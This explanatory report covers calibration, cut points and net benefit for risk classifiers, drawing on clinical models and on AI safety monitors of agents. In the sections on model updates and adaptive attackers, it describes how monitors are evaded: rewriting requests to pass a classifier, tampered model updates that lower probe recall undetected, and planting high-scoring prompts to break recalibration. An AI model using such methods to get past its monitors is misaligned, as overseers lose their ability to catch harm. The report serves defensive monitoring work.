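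Some calibration error will remain, and the operator can allow for it by moving the cut point. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 4%, where the threshold for treatment is 5% because catching one case is worth 19 false alarms. If the prediction is too low, leaving the patient untreated could be a serious mistake, while needless treatment does little harm. For a given amount of calibration error, Rothblum and Yona choose the cut point that minimises the worst possible loss relative to the best cut point in hindsight. This differs from the usual threshold when one kind of mistake is sufficiently worse than the other, and if misses are worse, it moves towards treating more people. The method is harder to use where harm is very rare. With a threshold of 1% and a possible error of one percentage point, even an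 action with a stated probability of zero might be worth escalating.

### Measurements on AI safety classifiers

In an early study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Guard models are language models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. To get a probability, they compared the scores each model gave the words for "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on answers, from MD-Judge. Most of the guards they examined closely were overconfident, making most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

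ECE varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a figure from one benchmark is a poor guide to ECE on another. On prompts that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, WildGuard classified well but was poorly calibrated, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

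Liu and colleagues compared a guard's confidence in its own label with how often the label was right, which is not quite the calibration that a cut point needs. A group of predictions at 95% confidence can contain overconfident "safe" labels and underconfident "unsafe" ones whose errors cancel. They also tried two ways to improve calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a constant to make probabilities less extreme, helped more with answers. Contextual calibration, which uses an input without content to measure a model's bias towards one label and then removes that bias, worked well on prompts and needs no labelled data.

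*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Fixed rules look for violations such as missing permissions, and a logistic regression gives the plan a risk score based on nine features, including its length and cost. The researchers recalibrated the score on 60 synthetic cases, using Platt scaling and isotonic regression separately. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.013, about 6.5 times lower than before. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome), at 0.038 against 0.041. The researchers chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit so few cases, which seems sensible.

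This monitor uses the score mainly to decide what to do when a plan breaks exactly one critical rule. It blocks the plan if the score is 0.75 or above and otherwise asks the user. Adding the score to the rules raised the share of plans that got the right treatment, out of four possible, from 36.7% to 64.1%. But it isn't clear that calibration produced the gain. Accuracy was almost the same with cut points of 0.30 and 0.10 instead of 0.75 and 0.70, so the exact probabilities hardly mattered. The evidence is also thin. The test had 128 cases built from templates, and the three stated parts of the dataset add up to 491 cases, although the whole has 428.

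### Limiting harm among allowed cases

An operator may want to promise that no more than a certain share of allowed cases will be harmful. If scores were perfectly calibrated, allowing only cases that score below 0.05 would keep that share under 5%. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested whether this works for fast models that return a score instead of text. The maker of Jev, one of these models, advertises calibrated probabilities, but Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.034 on one moderation dataset and 0.29 on a dataset for filtering scientific documents.

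They first show which calibration error matters:

rate of harm among allowed cases = average score of allowed cases + average of (true probability − score) among allowed cases.

A classifier with a low ECE can still exceed the limit, because ECE uses the absolute size of calibration errors across all cases, while the second term uses signed errors across only the allowed cases.

Their experiment compared three ways of choosing the cut point, with limits from 5% to 50%. The naive rule sets the cut point equal to the limit. The empirical rule allows as many harmless cases as it can while the observed rate on a calibration set stays within the limit. The third, Learn Then Test, is a statistical method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. It goes through a list of candidate cut points in an order fixed beforehand. For each one, it counts the allowed calibration cases, N, and the harmful ones among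 them, K, and calculates how likely so few harmful cases would be if the true rate equalled the limit, α:

p = sum from k = 0 to K of C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from N. If p is at most 10%, the method approves the cut point and tries the next. At the first failure it stops, and it uses the approved cut point that allows the most cases. If it approves none, every case gets the cautious treatment, such as a block.

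| Rule | Settings with a measurable result, of 282 | Over the limit in the test | Largest excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 3.5 |

The empirical rule fails about half the time because it picks a cut point that just meets the limit on the calibration data, so chance alone can push the test result over. Naive cut points can also be too strict. At a limit of 15%, Jev's naive cut point on the moderation dataset allowed 68.7% of harmless prompts, while Learn Then Test allowed 96.8% and stayed within the limit.

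To stay reliable, the method often approves no cut point. At a limit of 5%, it approved one in only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. Between 44% and 67% of Messoudi and Mansar's test cases were positive, and two of their six datasets concerned document filtering, where "positive" means relevant, not harmful. Real deployments would need far lower limits, since 5% is 500 times the rate of harm in the coding agent's low tier. To approve a cut point at a limit of 0.01%, the method needs about 23,000 labelled allowed actions, none of them harmful. The guarantee also requires that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

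### When the underlying model changes

An update to the model can break that requirement even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They trained each probe on one version of a model and set its cut point to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then used the same probe and cut point on the next version and measured false positives and recall. They tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

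The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which were from a raw model to its instruction-following version. It at least doubled in two of the other nine, which were between later versions or training stages, and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

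| Update | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, raw to instruction-following | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

At the first update's rates, the coding agent's 999,000 harmless actions would produce about 151,000 false alarms a month instead of 10,000, an increase its reviewers would notice. The second failure is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. The probe missed more than half of the harmful prompts it had caught before, and reviewers would have seen only a shorter queue. This was the only case of its kind in the study, so we don't know how common such failures are.

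Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, a check on AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Rescoring stored harmless prompts and counting how many reached the cut point caught 93.6% of those cases, with false alarms on 11.4% of the unaffected combinations. In most cases the harmless scores had shifted and either spread out or narrowed, but harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

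Resetting the cut point on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to within a few per cent of its target in all nine of the first comparisons. It didn't always restore recall, which ended at 35.1% for the first update in the table, below the original 39.6%. An attacker could also tamper with the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim planted ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% cut point falls near the tenth-highest score in the set, so ten planted prompts are enough to push it above the score of every harmless prompt. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

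### Attackers who adapt

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that researchers re-estimate these scores from time to time because their calibration drifts. Unlike heart surgery patients, attackers study an AI risk classifier to get a lower score. They can rewrite a harmful request until it passes, learning from each block what to change. A calibrated probability is an average over the cases that get a particular score, and attackers change which cases those are.

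Suppose attackers learn to rewrite half of the 650 harmful actions that the coding agent's classifier blocks, so that these 325 fall in the low tier. The low tier's rate of harm rises from 0.01% to 0.04%, the high tier's falls from 32.5% to 19.4%, and recall falls from 90% to 58%. The base-rate correction can't fix this, because the base rate is still 0.1% and the correction moves all probabilities in the same direction, while here the low ones should rise and the high ones should fall. Liu and colleagues' jailbreak results are consistent with this kind of damage. Their attacks were meant for chat models, not guards, so attacks aimed at a guard might do more damage.

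Re-measurement can detect a change only if the sample includes the actions affected. Rescoring stored harmless prompts would not detect it, since harmless actions score as before. If reviewers check a random 10,000 allowed actions each month, they should find about four harmful ones instead of one, but in about one month in five they would find two or fewer and might not suspect anything. Rescoring a stored set of labelled harmful prompts would reveal a model update that weakens the classifier, but not new attacks, because the set contains only old ones.

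Shire and Kim tested a related threat, an attacker who controls the model update. In three of five attempts on one category of harm, the attacker cut the probe's recall without setting off either the AUROC check or a check on harmless scores. A further check, using a secret set of labelled harmful prompts, caught all three, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it.

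With enough fresh labels, the operator can recalibrate so that the low tier's stated risk becomes 0.04% and any cost calculation uses the right number. But the 325 actions would still run, because they now score the same as harmless actions, and neither recalibration nor a new cut point can separate cases with equal scores. To catch them, the developer has to retrain the classifier or give it information it didn't have.

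## How does net benefit show whether acting on the score is worth it?

Ranking and calibration can favour different classifiers. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for the method of that name, describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these two facts which model to use. Net benefit puts catches and false alarms on one scale. It is the share of cases that are true positives minus the weighted share that are false positives, where the weight is the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss.

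### Deriving the threshold probability

The multiplier follows from the threshold probability, t. Suppose that a false alarm costs A and a miss costs M, each compared with the right decision on the same case. For a case with probability p of being harmful, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because it is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Not acting has an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal when p is

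t = A / (A + M).

Acting has the lower expected loss above t. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula from the loss of treating a healthy patient and the profit of treating a sick one. The threshold depends only on the ratio A/M, so doubling both A and M leaves it unchanged. The odds at the threshold, t/(1 − t), equal A/M. If the coding agent's operator would accept up to 199 false alarms to catch one harmful action, A/M is 1/199 and t is 1/200, or 0.5%.

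Few people can state such a ratio directly. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking a doctor how many men they would biopsy, at most, to find one aggressive prostate cancer. A doctor who answers ten accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so t is 10%. For the operator, the question is how many actions a reviewer should read, at most, to catch one harmful action. An answer of 200 makes t 0.5%.

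The threshold also depends on how well the intervention works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth giving to people whose risk is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. The figure of 199 false alarms also assumes that the operator's reviewers stop every harmful action they see. If they stop only half, escalating a harmful action is worth half as much, and the threshold rises to about 1%.

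### Acting on the score, on everything or on nothing

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which evaluates models by their net benefit, in 2006, as Vickers and colleagues recount. The underlying measure is older. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce. The formula is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

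where TP is the number of harmful cases that the policy acts on, FP the number of harmless ones and N the number of all cases.

In the coding agent's month, blocking the high tier and escalating the middle one means acting on 902 harmful actions and 19,098 harmless ones. We assume for simplicity that a needless block is as bad as a needless escalation. At a threshold of 0.5%, 199 false alarms cancel out one catch, so the 19,098 false alarms cancel out about 96 catches. The net benefit is about 806 per million actions, the same as catching 806 harmful actions with no false alarms. Acting on every action catches all 1,000 harmful ones, but the 999,000 false alarms cancel out about 5,020 catches, for a net benefit of about −4,020 per million. Acting on nothing has a net benefit of 0. At this threshold, using the classifier is therefore better than letting the agent run unchecked, which is better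 than acting on every action.

The formula also gives the value of each tier. The high tier alone has a net benefit of 643 per million. Escalating the middle tier adds 252 catches and 17,748 false alarms, which raises the total by 163.

Unlike recall, the 806 does not depend on how many harmful actions the operator missed. Reviewers can supply both counts if they examine every flagged action and judge each one correctly. The misses do affect a comparison with reviewing everything, because reviewing the low tier is worthwhile only if its rate of harm exceeds t. The random sample of 10,000 allowed actions put that rate at about 0.057% at most, so at a threshold of 0.5% the operator can leave the tier unreviewed.

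If a person already approves every action, the classifier helps mostly by saving reviews. For such cases, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing net benefit as needless interventions avoided. The classifier spares reviewers 979,902 harmless actions but lets 98 harmful ones through. If each miss is as bad as 199 false alarms, the 98 misses offset 19,502 of the reviews saved, which leaves the equivalent of 960,400 reviews avoided with no harm missed.

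Running the classifier may itself be a burden. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many tests a doctor would do, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 scans, they subtract 1/30 from the model's net benefit. An operator willing to run a perfect classifier on at most 10,000 actions per harmful one found would subtract 1/10,000, or 100 per million, which lowers the net benefit from 806 to 706 per million.

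### The ovarian tumour model

Doctors can, for example, use the risk estimate from ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients who entered their study between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on the 894 women described earlier, who joined a later study between 2015 and 2019. ADNEX ranked the women well by risk but underestimated that risk, and a surgeon couldn't tell from these results whether to rely on it.

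The usual threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% probability of cancer, which means accepting nine needless advanced operations for each cancer treated properly. The table compares four policies at that threshold. The counts for the recalibrated model follow from its published recall and false positive rate.

| Policy | Women with cancer who get advanced surgery | Women with benign tumours who get it | Net benefit |
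|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Follow the model | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Follow the recalibrated model | 427 | 269 | 0.444 |

The model's net benefit is 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for operating on everyone. Following the model instead of operating on everyone spares 296 women a needless advanced operation, which is worth about 33 cancers treated properly, but it misses 20 cancers. The gain is therefore about 13 cancers among 894 women, or 14 per thousand. It is small because the average risk is 49% and surgeons would operate at a risk of 10%, so operating on everyone is already a good policy, and even an excellent model can't improve on it by much. For the coding agent, by contrast, the base rate of 0.1% is below the threshold of 0.5%, so the classifier should be compared with acting on nothing.

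### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the truth but made some of the most familiar measures worse. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118 and the expected calibration error from 0.091 to 0.017, while the AUROC stayed at 0.91. But accuracy, the share of women whom the model put on the right side of the 10% threshold, fell from 79% to 69%, and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. Better calibration was almost guaranteed, because Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model on the same 894 women. The higher probabilities moved 13 more women with cancer above the threshold, along with 105 more women with benign tumours. That is about eight false alarms for each extra cancer, slightly fewer than the nine that a 10% threshold allows, so net benefit rose a little. Accuracy fell because it gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss, and the model made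 92 fewer correct decisions overall.

A measure is proper if, on average, no set of probabilities scores better on it than the correct ones. It is strictly proper, like the Brier score, if every other set scores worse. Van Calster and colleagues call net benefit and AUROC semi-proper, because wrong probabilities can tie with the correct ones but not beat them. In their simulation, 30% of people had the disease and the threshold was 10%. The correct probabilities had an accuracy of 41%, compared with 74% for a distorted model that divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed the higher ones towards 100%. But the distorted model's net benefit was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the correct probabilities and about 0.227 for treating everyone.

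Accuracy is even less useful where harm is rare. Letting every action of the coding agent run is 99.9% accurate. Blocking the high tier lowers accuracy to 99.83%, and escalating the middle tier as well lowers it to 98.08%, so accuracy is highest with no classifier. F1 leaves out the harmless actions that the policy correctly allows, and it can't be adjusted for how much worse it is to miss a harmful action than to flag a harmless one. F1 is 0.43 for blocking the high tier alone and 0.09 for also escalating the middle tier, although the second policy has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 0.5%.

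Accuracy is semi-proper only when the threshold is 50%, and F1 only when the threshold equals the base rate. Few real decisions have either threshold, so Van Calster and colleagues advise against both measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025). They assessed 32 measures against two criteria: a measure should be proper, and it should either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the costs of mistakes. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

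The guidance lists four essential items to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities for each outcome. Recall and the false positive rate can be reported as descriptive measures if they appear together.

Van Calster and colleagues wrote about medical decisions for individual patients and made no claim about tasks in which the number of true negatives is unclear, such as finding growths in an image. Some AI monitors have this problem. An agent's actions are easy to count, but when a classifier searches long conversations for harmful passages, there is no natural way to count the harmless ones. Cutting the text into shorter pieces raises the number of cases, N, and lowers net benefit per case, so a report should state what it counts as a case.

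### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. In the steps Vickers and colleagues give, the analyst picks a threshold, acts on every case with a stated probability at or above it, counts the true and false positives, and calculates the net benefit. The analyst then repeats this for other thresholds and does the same for acting on every case and on none. The threshold determines both which cases the analyst acts on and how much weight false positives get.

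For the coding agent, the net benefits per million actions are as follows.

| Threshold | False alarms that one catch is worth | Act on everything | Act on middle and high tiers | Act on high tier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 900 | 900 | 650 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 883 | 649 |
| 0.5% | 199 | −4,020 | 806 | 643 |
| 2% | 49 | −19,388 | 512 | 622 |
| 5% | 19 | −51,579 | −103 | 579 |

In each row, the policy with the highest net benefit is best for anyone who holds that row's threshold. If the score is calibrated, the classifier's own curve follows the best of the last three columns. It switches columns at 0.01% and 1.4%, the rates of harm in the low and middle tiers, and falls to zero at 32.5%, the rate in the high tier. Acting on everything always has zero net benefit when the threshold equals the base rate.

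When the net benefit lines of two strategies cross, the better choice depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless intervention. Vickers and colleagues describe an invented blood test for 100 men, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors currently biopsy all of them. Biopsying only the 72 with a positive test would avoid 25 needless biopsies but miss three cancers. Biopsying everyone has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 10% (16.7% against 16.4%). The lines cross at about 11%, and the test is better at 20%. So the test helps only doctors who consider a missed cancer less than about eight times as bad as a needless biopsy.

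In classical decision theory, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value, however small its lead, so net benefit has no minimum worthwhile difference. Vickers and colleagues argue that the lead doesn't have to be statistically significant either. In their example, a person who wants to get home quickly should take a bus route that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35, whether or not the difference is significant. They accept that confidence intervals can help in deciding whether to collect more data. That is often an option for a classifier that nobody has deployed yet, so an interval is worth reporting.

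### Choosing the threshold from the curve

The most serious mistake is to choose thresholds by looking at where the classifier does well. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of a model meant to guide cancer biopsies. Doctors typically biopsy at a threshold of around 10%, where the model does worse than biopsying everyone, so they should not use it. An analyst making this mistake might instead recommend using the model at thresholds between 25% and 50%, where its net benefit is highest.

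Published papers make this mistake. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* draws each curve over all thresholds from 0 to 1, finds where the model's line crosses the lines for treating all and treating none, and takes the interval between the crossings as the reasonable range. Any model with some positive net benefit would pass that test. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis* reports net benefit at a threshold of 13%, which maximizes the Youden index (recall minus the false positive rate). Van Calster and colleagues point out that this index treats recall and the false positive rate as equally important, which implies that the best threshold is the base rate. Both studies derive the value of a missed case from statistics, but only people who know the consequences can set that value.

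For the coding agent, the crossing method would give a reasonable range of 0.01% to 32.5%. The low end implies that a catch is worth 9,999 false alarms and the high end implies about two, but the range would be set without anyone asking the operator which is closer to the truth.

The remedy is to set the range of thresholds before calculating net benefit. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but limits its interpretation to a prespecified range of 5% to 30%, which represents decisions to escalate a sample to an expert or take more tissue. At a 5% threshold, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as a needless escalation, and at 30% it counts as about 2.3 times as bad. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher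 net benefit than both defaults throughout that range.

*Seven Common Errors* lists other problems that apply to AI classifiers. Some analysts never say which decision the score is for, even though a curve for blocking accounts would need a different range of thresholds from one for delaying answers. Others correct the AUROC for overfitting but not the decision curve. Chance can also make a curve jagged when few cases have probabilities near a given threshold. The article recommends smoothing the curve but notes that some statisticians prefer to show the raw data.

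### Cost curves and Brier scores

Computer scientists have developed a parallel method that measures losses instead of benefits. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves with cost curves, and in particular with the Brier curve. Its horizontal axis is the threshold t, as in a decision curve. The costs of a false alarm and a miss always add up to 2, which gives

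Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/N + t × FP/N],

where FN is the number of harmful cases that the policy misses. Millard and colleagues show that

net benefit = base rate − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t)).

At a threshold of 0.5%, the coding agent's 98 misses and 19,098 false alarms give a Brier loss of 386 per million. Dividing that loss by 1.99 and subtracting the result from the base rate of 1,000 per million again gives a net benefit of 806 per million. At any single threshold, the classifier with the lowest Brier loss therefore has the highest net benefit, so the choice between the two plots is a matter of preference.

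A decision curve can usefully borrow an idea from cost curves. For each threshold, the analyst calculates the net benefit of every possible cut point and plots the highest. Millard and colleagues call this the upper envelope, and its distance from the ordinary curve shows how much net benefit recalibration alone could add. For example, the miscalibrated version of the coding agent's classifier stated a probability of 0.2% for the middle tier, where the true rate was 1.4%. With a threshold of 0.5%, an operator who trusted that number would act only on the high tier and get a net benefit of 643 catches per million actions. The upper envelope is 806, so miscalibration reduces the net benefit by 163. In a small sample, the envelope overstates the achievable net benefit because the choice of the best cut point partly reflects chance.

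The two methods differ when an analyst wants one number for many thresholds. The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it averages the loss over every threshold from 0 to 1. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that no clinician would use most of those thresholds. In the coding agent example, suppose a worse classifier gives the middle and low tiers the same probability. Its Brier score is only 0.4% worse than the original's, but at a threshold of 0.5% its net benefit is a fifth lower.

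Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept the objection but keep the score. They average the loss only over thresholds from a to b:

bounded Brier score = [average of (y − s′)² − average of (y − y′)²] / (b − a).

Here y is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, and s is the stated probability. The values s′ and y′ are s and y after moving any value outside the range to the nearest end of the range. For the range from 0.1% to 1%, the worse classifier's bounded score is 711 per million, 76% higher than the original's 405.

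The range of risk thresholds used to compare models can change which one is chosen. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer. Doctors have recommended preventive treatment starting at risks of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, and one model was trained to do well around 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than those of its rivals, at 0.0415 against 0.0263, and its AUROC of 0.591 was below the best rival's 0.606. But between 1.66% and 3%, its bounded Brier score was the lowest, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

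They argue that the threshold is usually uncertain and that researchers mostly ignore this. They used a language model to help survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, which amounts to net benefit with both kinds of mistake weighted equally. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score. When the number of reviews is fixed, by contrast, they recommend ranking measures.

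Millard and colleagues are more cautious about any average, because it adds up losses from situations with different stakes. Net benefit holds the value of a catch constant and lets the loss from a false alarm rise with the threshold, while the Brier curve holds the sum of the losses from a miss and a false alarm constant. Neither assumption holds in general in the medical cases they examine. An older man considering a biopsy has fewer years to gain from it and a higher risk of complications, so both losses change, and not necessarily by equal amounts. Flores and colleagues concede that their averages have a clear meaning only if the loss from a miss is the same at every threshold.

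An AI operator can often avoid the dispute, because no average is needed if one classifier has the highest net benefit at every threshold in the range. If the classifiers' net benefit curves cross, the operator has to say how likely or important each part of the range is, and a bounded score with a stated weighting is better than an ordinary Brier score.

### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

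All these methods need a cost ratio, which may be unknown for severe AI harms. The problem also arises outside AI. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that an analyst needs only a range of thresholds that covers what sensible people might choose. In their example, a urologist would biopsy nobody with a risk below 5%, partly because biopsies cause infections in about 4% of men, and can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. They add that a doctor with no idea what threshold to use couldn't act on a predicted probability anyway.

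This reply works for ordinary harms. Suppose a needless review costs the coding agent's operator $5 and a harmful action does between $250 and $5,000 of damage. The threshold is between about 0.1% and 2%. Throughout that range, acting on the upper two tiers has a higher net benefit than both defaults, so the operator can adopt the classifier without choosing an exact threshold. The only open question is whether to escalate the middle tier if the damage is close to $250.

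The reply fails when the range is so wide that the best policy changes within it. If the damage could be anything from $1,000 to $5 million, the threshold ranges from 0.5% down to 0.0001%. Reviewing the 980,000 actions in the low tier would cost $4.9 million and catch 98 harmful ones, or $50,000 for each one caught. If a harmful action does more than $50,000 in damage, reviewing everything is better than using the classifier, at least if reviewers miss nothing. The decision curve shows the threshold where the lines for the two policies cross, but not whether the operator's own threshold is above or below it.

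Averaging net benefit over the range of thresholds replaces the choice of a threshold with a choice of weights. A uniform average from 0.0001% to 0.5% gives 2% of its weight to thresholds below 0.01%, where reviewing everything is best. Bounded log loss, a related score from Flores and colleagues, gives equal weight to equal steps in log odds, so it would give those thresholds 54% of the weight. Neither weighting is based on knowledge of the harm.

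The data are also too sparse at these thresholds. The sample of 10,000 allowed actions leaves the low tier's rate of harm so uncertain that catching one more harmful action there could cost anywhere from about $9,000 to $290,000. Even an operator who knew that the damage was $50,000 couldn't tell which policy was better.

Net benefit also counts every miss equally. The 98 missed actions might be 97 deletions of test files and one leak of a customer database. An analyst can draw a separate curve for each kind of harm, with its own range of thresholds, but the worst kinds may never have occurred in the operator's data. If they haven't, every flag is a false alarm, and net benefit is negative for any classifier that flags anything. The analyst can estimate recall from constructed test cases, but then has to guess the base rate as well as how harmful a miss would be.

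An AI operator that chooses its own range of thresholds has a reason to set it too high, because it pays for the reviewers while strangers may suffer the missed harm. A patient who accepts a high threshold, by contrast, personally bears the risk of a missed cancer.

Even without agreement on how many false alarms one catch is worth, an operator can publish the ratio that its cut points imply. Escalating the middle tier is right only if one catch is worth at least about 70 false alarms, and leaving the low tier alone is right only if one catch is worth no more than 9,999. A regulator who believes one catch is worth 50,000 false alarms could then reject the policy without knowing how the operator chose it.

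## Where do the cut points go when there are three tiers and too few reviewers?

The net benefit calculated so far does not distinguish blocking an action from escalating it. A block takes no reviewer time but stops the action even if it is harmless, while an escalation takes a few minutes and depends on the reviewer's judgement. An operator with three tiers therefore needs two cut points, and can find both by comparing expected losses.

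### Deriving the two cut points

Suppose that a review costs 1 unit, a harmful action that runs costs 250 and a wrongly blocked action costs 10. Reviewers stop 80% of the harmful actions they see and, for simplicity, never reject a harmless one. For an action with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are

allow: 250p

escalate: 1 + 0.2 × 250p = 1 + 50p

block: 10(1 − p).

Escalating is cheaper than allowing once 200p exceeds 1, so the lower cut point is 0.5%. Blocking is cheaper than escalating once 60p exceeds 9, so the upper cut point is 15%. With R for the cost of a review, M for a harmful action that runs, B for a wrong block and c for the share of harm that reviewers catch, the general formulas are

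lower cut point = R / (cM)

upper cut point = (B − R) / (B + (1 − c)M).

| Probability of harm | Allow | Escalate | Block | Saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 9.95 | 0 |
| 1.4% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 3.8% | 9.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 25 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 32.5% | 81.3 | 17.3 | 6.8 | none |

The last column compares a review with whichever of allowing or blocking has the lower cost. It peaks at about 3.8%, where allowing and blocking would be equally good for an operator without reviewers. If a review cost more than about 7.7 units, escalation would never be the best choice and there would be no middle tier.

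The upper cut point depends heavily on the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. It would rise to 40% if they caught 95% and fall to 6.7% if they caught half, while the lower cut point would stay between 0.4% and 0.8%. In the coding agent's high tier, 32.5% of actions are harmful, so blocking that tier is right only if reviewers would catch less than about 93% of its harmful actions. An operator can measure the share reviewers actually catch by planting known harmful actions in the queue.

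The coding agent's three tiers have harm rates of 0.01%, 1.4% and 32.5%, so the cheapest policy is to allow the first, escalate the second and block the third. The table gives the monthly cost of this policy and three others.

| Policy | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, escalate, block | 24,500 | 30,600 | 13,500 | 68,600 |
| Escalate the high tier too | 24,500 | 30,600 | 34,500 | 89,600 |
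| Allow the middle tier, block the high tier | 24,500 | 63,000 | 13,500 | 101,000 |
| Allow everything | 24,500 | 63,000 | 162,500 | 250,000 |

Escalating the high tier instead of blocking it would keep 1,350 harmless actions from being blocked, but reviewers would let 130 harmful ones through, at a cost of 32,500. The 98 harmful actions in the low tier account for more than a third of the cheapest policy's cost, but reviewing that tier would cost 980,000 and prevent only 19,600 in harm.

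### When reviewers can read a third of the queue

These totals assume somebody reads all 18,000 escalated actions. Suppose the review budget, the number of cases people can examine in the month, is only 6,000. If the operator picks 6,000 actions at random from the middle tier and lets the other 12,000 run, reviewers see 84 of the tier's 252 harmful actions. The middle tier then costs 52,200, which raises the total from 68,600 to 90,200.

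The operator also has to decide what happens to cases that nobody reads. Blocking the 12,000 unread cases would stop 11,832 harmless actions and raise the total to about 166,500, though it may seem safer. A report that gives only the cut points leaves out this default, which matters more here than the shortage of reviewers.

Picking at random ignores any differences in risk that the score could identify within the tier. Suppose 3% of the 6,000 highest-scoring actions in the middle tier are harmful, compared with 0.6% of the other 12,000. Reviewing just those 6,000 would bring the total to 71,000, only 2,400 more than reviewing the whole tier.

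Net benefit can account for limited review capacity. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit achievable under a resource constraint the "realized net benefit" and point out that an analyst can calculate it before anyone uses the model. For the coding agent at a threshold of 0.5%, the net benefit was 806 per million actions. Counting only the flags that somebody acts on lowers it to 697 if 6,000 reviews are assigned at random, but only to 794 if they go to the highest-scoring actions.

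Singh and colleagues distinguish an absolute constraint, such as having only three intensive-care beds, from a relative one, such as surgical beds that a hospital can convert for very high-risk patients. Converting beds recovers some of the net benefit lost to the shortage, but each false positive then does more harm. An AI operator has a similar option if engineers from other teams can review cases on busy days. Their time costs more, so they should get only the cases where a review brings more benefit.

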